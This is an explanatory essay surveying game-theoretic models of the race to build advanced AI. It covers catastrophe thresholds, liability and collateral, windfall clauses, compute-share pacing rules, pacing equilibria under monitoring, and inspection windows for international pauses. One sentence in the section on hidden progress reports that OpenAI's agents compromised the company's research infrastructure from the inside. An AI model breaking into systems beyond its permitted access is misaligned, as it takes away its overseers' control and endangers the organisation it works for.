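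Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings higher payoffs in the meantime. When c is 20, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. But over many rounds, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each, two countries with fixed strategies can sustain restraint if staying careful gives each a payoff at least 1.3 higher per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 12.

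In all these cases, deterrence depends on whether a player's own restraint lowers the total chance of catastrophe. Restraint prevents the whole danger if the rival would also hold back, but it prevents nothing if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, in which case the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant.

Restraint can help even against a rival that deploys, if each deployment adds danger. Suppose that in the table above, each player's AGI independently had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if it came second. Two deployments would raise the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent. Against a rival that deploys, a player would then expect a payoff of about −75 from deploying too and −50 from holding back. Holding back would be best whatever the rival did, and a larger loss would strengthen the case for it. AI would fit this example only if the first powerful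 system did not prevent later ones from doing harm.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, applies the argument to the estimates that people in the industry give. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a player that builds superintelligence alone either wins or loses control of it, and if nobody builds it, nothing changes. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause if the chance of losing control is above

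$$\frac{\text{value of winning}}{\text{value of winning}+\text{cost of catastrophe}}.$$

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a developer should prefer a mutual pause to building alone once the risk of catastrophe reaches 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so they should prefer a mutual pause if they think a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

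As in the table above, the prize is 10, the deployment cost is 1 and the loss is 100. Only the first deployment is dangerous here. The game changes with the chance of catastrophe as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 4.3% | Both players prefer a race to a mutual pause |
| 4.3% to 8.2% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8.2% to 90% | Coordination game |
| Above 90% | Neither player wants to deploy |

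If the loss rises to 1,000, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only for risks between about 0.45 and 0.9 percent, and a coordination game for nearly all higher risks. The 90 percent limit doesn't change. A larger catastrophe can make a mutual pause stable once both players expect it, but it doesn't make holding back the better choice against a rival that deploys.

One objection is that a player can't risk being wrong about its rival. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that falling months behind on AGI could mean falling behind permanently, and that either side could too easily break out of an agreement. How bad losing would be affects how much reassurance each side needs to hold back, but not the essay's threshold, which compares building alone with a mutual pause. The payoff table gives a player nothing if its rival succeeds. If domination by that rival were as bad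 as a catastrophe, the player would need to think its rival at least 37 percent likely to hold back, instead of 4 percent.

Another reason for pessimism, according to Tan, is that by the time players decide whether to deploy, the race has already begun and the rival's acceleration is the default. This is plausible late in a race, when a rival could deploy within days, but weaker earlier, when governments still have time to agree on limits and check compliance. A company also needs all of its several rivals to hold back. If each of five rivals is independently 80 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five will is 33 percent.

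The coordination game therefore seems to better describe rivals who can still stop each other from deploying and believe the risk is substantial. Modellers still disagree. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that each does best by sabotaging the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether going fast clearly benefits even a selfish developer.

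### Making the careless developer pay

Liability would fall only on the player that deploys, so it wouldn't cancel out when a player compares leading with following. In the example with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, leading is better than following by 4. A liability of 8, payable only if the AGI fails, has an expected cost of 4 and removes that advantage.

A larger prize requires a larger liability. Tan calculates that if the winner takes everything, a liability of 2D (200 in the example) would make a player deploy only when the two players' combined expected payoff is positive. Liability ordinarily needs to cover only harm to others, because the person who causes an accident already considers their own losses. Here, the player's own loss doesn't affect its decision, so the liability has to cover that loss too. Including harm to the public would raise the liability further.

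No court could collect this money after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and no company could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin. To address the first problem, Tan proposes taking the collateral before deployment. The developer would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

Collateral creates a different incentive from the liability in the equations, because a developer pays the liability only if its AGI fails but loses the collateral whenever it deploys without certification. With a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, collateral of 4 deters an uncertified deployment as strongly as a liability of 8. But a developer with a certificate faces no further penalty under the scheme, so the scheme's value depends on whether the certifiers can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

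Liability for smaller disasters is easier to collect, though a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up that would go bankrupt after a $1 billion accident has little more to lose from a $50 billion one. Insurance could cover some of the damages a company can't pay, but existential risks are commercially uninsurable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial coverage, and finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from events such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

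Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a specialized insurer that they own jointly. The insurer would have its own money at stake and could inspect developers' precautions or charge careless developers more. Trout expects precautions against survivable catastrophes to reduce existential risk too, to the extent that the two have the same causes. They surely share some causes, but a developer could prevent the accidents that insurers pay for while neglecting a rarer failure that insurers would never pay for, because nobody would survive to make a claim.

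### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to make winning less valuable relative to losing. In Tan's model, giving the follower a larger share S of the prize reduces the advantage of leading. With the same numbers, leading stops being better than following when the follower gets 40 percent of the prize. The share has to be 49.5 percent to prevent deployment whenever the players' combined expected payoff is negative, whatever the size of the prize. If the prize is split equally, leading brings only the cost of deployment.

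A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to spread the benefits of AI, and Bova and colleagues add it to the 2013 race model. All developers promise to donate a share τ of the prize if they win. Each regards the donation as some fraction d as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces the enmity, e, that drives their decisions to

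$$e\times\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

In the earlier example, the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and everyone's capability is public. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 0.6. If the developers promise half the prize to causes they value fairly highly, with d = 0.3, effective enmity falls to 0.29 and the leader chooses to be completely safe. Its expected payoff rises to 0.85, even though it gives away half its winnings, because it no longer faces a 40 percent chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

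Developers might therefore join voluntarily. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, Bova and colleagues find that teams benefit from promising the entire prize if they don't yet know their capabilities and d is no more than about 0.4. They will accept less appealing donations when the race is more dangerous, since they have more to gain from safety. A leader that would have been completely safe anyway lacks this reason to join.

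The size of these gains depends heavily on the 2013 model, in which the top score always wins and a small fall in enmity can make the leader much safer. Sharing money also does little to reduce a rival's fear of military or political domination. One developer outside the agreement could still race for the whole prize, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor joins.

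The promise must also be enforceable after the race, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would make it pay. If everyone thought the winner had only a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise, the leader in the example would choose a safety level of 0.74 instead of 1.

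## How much of the speed comes from the prize and how much from shared risk?

AI developers race partly to win a prize and partly because they ignore the harm they might cause others. How much each contributes determines whether sharing the prize or imposing liability would slow the race more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, calculates the two contributions for three AI labs in an illustrative scenario. The prize explains more of the racing if full-speed development is very dangerous, and the ignored harm explains more if the danger is moderate.

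### A model of the takeoff period

The paper covers only the takeoff period and uses a model that Gan first set out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centers and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the split is 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The safety share is close to the 6 percent that Anthropic disclosed for a week in July 2026. A lab's total compute doubles every six months, however fast its research goes.

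Research speeds up as compute grows and as AI models improve. With the same compute, it is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. A lab at full speed therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish. But quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. If a lab gives capability research a constant share x of its compute, the takeoff period lasts

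$$T(x)=12\,\log_2\!\left(1+1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent adds only about four months, because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda=\bigl(h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\bigr)\,e^{-S},$$

where F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which continues during a pause. The term k(F)Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and a pause ends it at once. S is safety knowledge. It lowers both kinds of danger at every later stage, and a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent cuts all later hazard by about 64 percent.

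A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger. With the paper's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure increases it.

### When does a lab accept another month of delay?

A catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. Otherwise each lab keeps its existing business, worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π. A lab's expected payoff is

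$$U=\Pr(\text{no catastrophe})\times e^{-rT}\times(B+\Pi p),$$

where r is the monthly discount rate and p is the lab's chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by $e^{\kappa}$, so κ measures how decisive the race is.

Let V be the amount by which the total hazard over the takeoff period falls if all N labs take one month longer. Under a common rule, they slow down together and nobody's chance of winning changes. Each lab gains V from the lower danger and loses r because its payoff comes a month later. The labs do better by accepting the delay if

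$$V\ge r.$$

A lab that delays alone removes only its own part of the danger, which Gan sets at V/N. The other labs benefit as much as it does, but it ignores their benefit. If the prize went to a lab at random, so that speed didn't matter, the lab would accept the delay if V/N ≥ r, or

$$V\ge Nr.$$

In a race, the lab also loses some of its chance at the prize. When the labs are level, each has a chance of 1/N, and a month's delay lowers it by κ(N − 1)/N². As a proportion of everything the lab expects to have, B + Π/N, this costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which means

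$$V\ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

In the paper's model, three labs compete for a prize worth three times one lab's business (so π = 0.5), with a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and κ = 0.075. A month's delay then lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Discounting brings the total loss to 2.75 percent. Because the lab's delay removes only a third of the danger, V has to be three times that loss, or about 8.3 percent.

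In the paper's scenario, V is larger when labs move faster, so they speed up until V is large enough that they would accept a delay. The table shows where they stop speeding up in a race, under a common rule, and with either cause of racing removed.

| | V needed to accept a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
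| Race in which each lab counts the harm it does to the others | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### What the common rule requires

Giving capability research 0.06 percent of compute is almost a pause. The takeoff period ends after 69 months only because compute has by then grown nearly 3,000-fold. About 64 of those months pass before capability reaches the halfway point, and the second half takes less than five. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* criticizes constant limits on research compute because they add time mostly while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

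Less extreme rules achieve much less. If every lab gives capability research 10 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe is 52 percent, and at 5 percent it is 40 percent. If the rule may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best share is 7.7 percent, which leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share at 15 percent from January 2027. They estimate that this would cause a delay of about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. The formula above gives a delay of about seven months for the same cap.

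Labs also go much faster when there are more of them. Two labs would use 11 percent of their compute for capability research, with a 53 percent risk. Four or five would use 95 percent, which is everything except the fixed safety share, and would finish in under 15 months with an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that when all labs move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard at that speed doesn't depend on how many labs there are.

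### Prize or shared risk?

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if labs first start counting the harm they do to one another, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

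The order matters because the two causes multiply. Competing for the prize raises a lab's loss from a month's delay from 0.25 to 2.75 percent, a factor of 11. Ignoring the other labs' losses then triples the fall in hazard that the lab requires, making it 33 times as large as under the common rule. The factors of 11 and 3 are the same in either order, so they describe the two causes more reliably than the percentages do.

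If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the racing requirement is only 6.9 times that of the common rule. Shared risk still contributes a factor of 3, but the prize now contributes a factor of only 2.3. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it is the first change made and 20 percent if it is the second, or 44 percent on average. A common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 percent.

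The prize matters less here because of how Gan fits the model. Nobody has measured how much a head start helps an AI lab win, so the paper assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, calculates V at that speed, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and shared risk don't explain. When the danger is lower, V is lower, and less is left to attribute to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, V would be 0.63 percent, and the labs would go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest. The contest's share falls to zero when that chance is about 11.8 percent.

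Surveys of AI researchers that the paper cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't limited to a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous than average. Still, someone who accepted them even for a full-speed takeoff wouldn't need the prize to explain this race.

The fitted contest is not implausibly strong. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize only 55 percent of the time, which seems low if early leads in AI compound. But the speed of the race is very sensitive to κ, so the model can explain an assumed speed but can't predict one. If κ were half as large, the labs would use 8 percent of their compute for capability research, and if it were twice as large, they would use 95 percent.

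The other inputs are also judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. Gan's figure for how much safety research achieves comes from the same example, where the risk is around 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. Gan instead uses 40 percent as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. If the pause left the risk above about 49 percent, no value of κ would make racing labs choose the assumed speed.

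Even within the AI Futures Project, people disagree about how well such a regime would work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects that in practice companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

A takeoff period shorter than about 13 months causes the same failure, and the forecasts cited in the paper have medians from 9 to 18 months. A short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so slowing down adds more exposure. But if κ stays at 0.075 instead of being refitted, labs race at the 95 percent maximum in a 9- or 12-month takeoff, and removing the contest first still closes just over 90 percent of the gap.

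The results also depend on the discount rate, which the paper sets at 3 percent a year, a low rate for a company. At 9 percent, even the common rule would stop at a 12 percent risk, and removing the contest first would close only about three-quarters of the gap.

### When one lab slows down

Suppose one of the three labs adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent on its own. Its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the lab instead limits itself to a 5 percent share, it achieves 28 percent of the common rule's gain, and at a 10 percent share it achieves 30 percent.

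The rivals slow down because the restrained lab has almost no chance of winning. Each rival now has an almost even chance, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. An extra month of speed raises its expected payoff by about 2.3 percent through the prize, down from 2.5 percent before, and that drop is too small to stop the race.

A pledge by all three labs wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent that a racing lab requires.

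Anthropic has started to slow some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation and describes voluntary first steps. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed a large training run by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long each step would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The proposed legal waiting period would delay it by three and a half to five months, and the 14-day version by about four weeks if it applied throughout the takeoff period. The postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are about timing, so they don't test the model's 27 percent figure,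 but they suggest that the steps are much smaller than the restraint the model considers.

### If every lab published its findings

In this model, labs can also reach the slower pace without a common rule if they all publish their capability findings as soon as they have them. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, and no lab can get ahead. If a lab slows down enough to delay the frontier by a month, every lab arrives a month later, and the total hazard falls by the full V. The lab therefore accepts the delay if V is at least r, just as under a common rule, and the risk falls to 6 percent.

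Bostrom's warning about openness concerns developers who end up closer together but can still win by being slightly ahead, whereas in Gan's ideal case developers can no longer win anything by being faster.

Actual publication would fall somewhere between these cases. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and any research it keeps private restores its reason to hurry. Someone would also have to enforce publication. The model leaves out foreign developers, who would see the published findings too. Publishing only within one country would require a way to keep the findings from leaking abroad.

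### Safety audits without a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also said they would work to stop their AI from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

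*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the text is one page long and leaves open the possibility of later laws. The agreement sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

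In the model, the accord therefore doesn't slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research or do it better. To estimate the effect, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. If the labs kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But they respond by raising capability research to 75 percent, so the risk falls only to 54 percent. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

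This is another case of risk compensation, which also occurs if audits make safety research more productive. The labs then race faster, which cancels about 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The model probably exaggerates the response to a higher safety share. A lab that spends 75 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety has none left to serve customers. This doesn't hurt the labs in the model, because their payoffs exclude revenue earned during the takeoff period, but a real company would lose its income and perhaps its investors.

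Because of the same omission, the paper has to hold the safety share fixed. If labs could choose it, they would move compute from customers to safety without losing anything. The model can therefore show how labs' speed responds to a given safety share, but not how much they would choose to invest in safety. It also doesn't represent the auditing itself, so it can't show whether an auditor would find a dangerous AI model or persuade a company to stop using one.

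The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum safety share that would leave companies less room to respond by speeding up. They would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. They would also have to publish their safety results and most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve capability would then supply all the compute for that work but share the benefit with its competitors.

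## Can developers slow down together if they can watch each other?

In Gan's model of three labs, a pledge to slow down would collapse without enforcement. Each lab sets its pace only once, so its rivals can't respond if it breaks the pledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. They find that these firms can hold each other to a safe pace without a government if the technology is dangerous enough. But at intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race even though both would prefer not to.

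### Racing and pacing

Speeds run from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a firm's capability, A, is the total of its past progress. As before, the hazard begins when the more capable firm passes the safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Until a disaster, each firm earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_{\text{own}}-\beta A_{\text{rival}}},\qquad \alpha>\beta>0.$$

Suppose α = 2 and β = 1. One unit of progress then multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63 percent. If both firms advance one unit, each earns about 2.7 times its original profit.

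The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand. When the firms are level, they race while below the threshold, where there is no danger, and then stay at it by developing at speed g. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, and the leader decides when, if ever, to stop and let it do so.

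### When is each strategy an equilibrium?

Whether developers can slow down together depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which a race from the threshold would be worth as much to each firm as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise as the firms get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, only lasting pacing is an equilibrium of the two.

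With g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows what each strategy is worth to a firm if both firms start level at the threshold and follow that strategy forever. The values are multiples of the firm's current rate of profit, and the discount rate is 3.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Racing only |
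| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Both |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

At the lower cutoff, the firms are equally well off racing together or pacing together. Their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1 if both race, and at half that rate but with no hazard if both pace. Both firms are therefore better off racing together if the hazard is below 0.5. Pacing cannot last in that case, because either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing alone. Its rival can't get ahead, so the hazard is no higher than in a joint race, and a slower rival only increases the racing firm's profit.

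The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader slows down even if its rival will race no matter what. By slowing to the pace of safety, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α = 1 but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The damage from its rival's progress is the same either way. So the leader slows down if the hazard is above 1, and racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium.

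The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows down too. Between the two cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm only if its rival does the same.

These hazards are high. At 0.5, a race has a 39 percent chance of ending in disaster by the time profits have grown 2.7-fold. The firms accept this much danger because they count only their own profits, which grow very fast in this example.

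Faster safety progress favors pacing mainly because firms give up less growth to match it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.4 no longer rules out pacing. But when the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also weakens the case for pacing, because it keeps racing firms closer to the threshold and so makes a race less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first if each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before.

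But even very fast safety progress may not eliminate racing. If the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same, racing remains an equilibrium in the model up to a slope of about 7.5 when g is 0.5, and up to a slope of 4 no matter how close g comes to 1.

### When both firms would rather pace

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like the coordination game from the first section. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead, exactly at the safety threshold. If it races immediately, its expected payoff is 0.345. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then races on, its expected payoff is 0.340. The same equations give 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. The leader does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to reciprocate.

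The longer firms wait to start pacing, the harder it becomes. With a constant hazard of 0.75, two level firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up before a race would have raised their profits by about 9 percent. Otherwise, they race even under the pacing strategy.

Firms can also base their choices on past behavior, for example by pacing until someone stops and then racing forever. Between the cutoffs, the threat to race forever is believable and sustains pacing. But cooperation isn't always safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that patient firms can sometimes earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns developing beyond the safety threshold.

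### When progress stays hidden until release

AI companies use new AI systems internally before releasing them. In a variant of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag, L. A firm that cheats on pacing can therefore develop at full speed during the lag while its rival still paces, and gains a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it can't exceed full speed and so never closes the gap, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

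With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds,$$

where r is the discount rate. The first term covers the period when the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the benefit of the lasting lead. Pacing holds if B(L) is no more than the value of pacing, 0.40 in the example. The critical lag is the longest one that meets this condition.

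| Hazard | Critical lag | How much full-speed development would raise a firm's own profit in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 238% |
| 1 or more | No limit | – |

At hazards of 1 or more, even a permanent lead isn't worth the danger, so pacing is possible at any lag. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard in this variant. The paper uses a weaker test of equilibrium here, which doesn't cover what a firm would do in situations that never arise.

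The lag matters because it hides progress. As AI systems speed up research, a constant three-month wait before release will hide more of it, so a delay that allows pacing today may not allow it next year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside inspectors such as METR who work inside a company, report on internal models before release.

The variant also assumes that a model is harmless until its release. That is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure from the inside. If hidden models are dangerous, a cheater faces the hazard sooner, which makes cheating less attractive, but cheating also exposes everyone else to a danger they don't know about.

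### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by the same economists, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is long enough, which in the paper's numerical example means more than 15 times the average time until a race ends in disaster. So even quite slow monitoring is enough to rule out endless racing when a firm is sure its rival wants to avoid disaster.

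The delay in learning that a rival has stopped matters more when a firm doubts that the rival will stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that either firm may be irrational and never stop, and they vary the probability its rival assigns to this. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops.

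Suppose each firm thinks its rival is only 8 percent likely to be rational, and a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. With the paper's numbers, both firms can stop together if news takes about three units to arrive. If it takes one unit, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, firms become willing to stop first. More transparency can therefore do harm before it helps. But in this example the problem disappears once each firm thinks its rival is at least 12 percent likely to be rational, so it matters only when firms have almost no trust in each other.

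### Why shared danger restrains these firms

In Tan's model, the size of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision because the rival will deploy anyway. The same happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the two firms are equally capable and one is certain to keep racing. If the other firm slowed down, it would lose profit without reducing the hazard, which would then depend on its rival's capability.

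Firms can restrain each other when each can respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race, so the other player has no later move in which to reward restraint or punish a lack of it. Firms don't need to be able to restart, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, but firms can still hold each other back as long as each sees the other stop in time to do the same.

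The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also have profits to protect. They earn these throughout, even if they slow down, whereas a player in Tan's model gets nothing unless somebody deploys. Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore better fits companies with large existing businesses, while Tan's better fits a final, winner-take-all race.

### "I will slow down if you do"

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down", as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

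A binding conditional commitment would solve even a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two careful developers get 50 each, two fast ones get 32 each, and a lone fast developer gets 72. Suppose A commits to being careful if B is careful and fast if B is fast. B can then no longer get 72 and has to choose between 50 and 32, so it chooses to be careful.

The commitment works only if A can see what B is doing and react before the race is over. Otherwise B can pretend to be careful and collect 72. Developers could make disclosure conditional too, with each letting inspectors confirm its progress only if the other does. This would protect a developer from revealing its progress without learning the other's. But two developers who learned they were level might then be more tempted to race.

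### How long can an agreement last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much inspection such a bargain between two countries would need. The countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 2.5. If one secretly advances and isn't caught in time, it gets 3.2. If inspectors do catch it in time, the other country restarts its program, they race, and each gets 1.

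If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + q, which is no more than 2.5 if q is at least 32 percent. A 32 percent chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. A government that feared the consequences might insist on a much higher chance of detection.

Inspectors must find the secret program before it overtakes the other country's frozen one. If the country that is behind started its program at the beginning of the pause, inspectors would have 12 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, even though neither country's capability changes, so a program that starts later moves faster. Inspectors would have only 8.6 months if the program started after 12 months of compliance, and 5.7 months if it started after 24.

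The countries have to pay for more and more inspection to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent. By month 24, an agreement would be worth 0.70 to each country after these costs, less than the 1 each would get from racing. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. The table shows how other assumptions change that date.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
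|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the window shrinks whenever computing power keeps growing while capability is frozen, whatever the payoffs and costs. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow or stop the shrinking.

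The example makes the strong assumption that being overtaken is a lasting strategic loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the other country cheated would still finish the takeoff period first. If finishing first is what matters, the follower would gain much less by advancing secretly.

The threat to restart must also be believable. Under the catastrophe risks in Gan's main scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let a cheater pull ahead than race against it. No amount of inspection can then deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement is worthwhile until month 10.4. Greater danger can therefore make an agreement more valuable while making the threat to restart less believable.

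### What would inspectors have to check?

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to check, because chips and data centers are physical objects. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and all training takes place in audited clusters. But counting chips doesn't show whether they are used to serve customers or train a stronger model, or whether new algorithms are getting more out of them.

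Speed is harder to observe because developers release models some time after building them. To measure current progress, inspectors need access to internal models and research, which companies consider valuable secrets.

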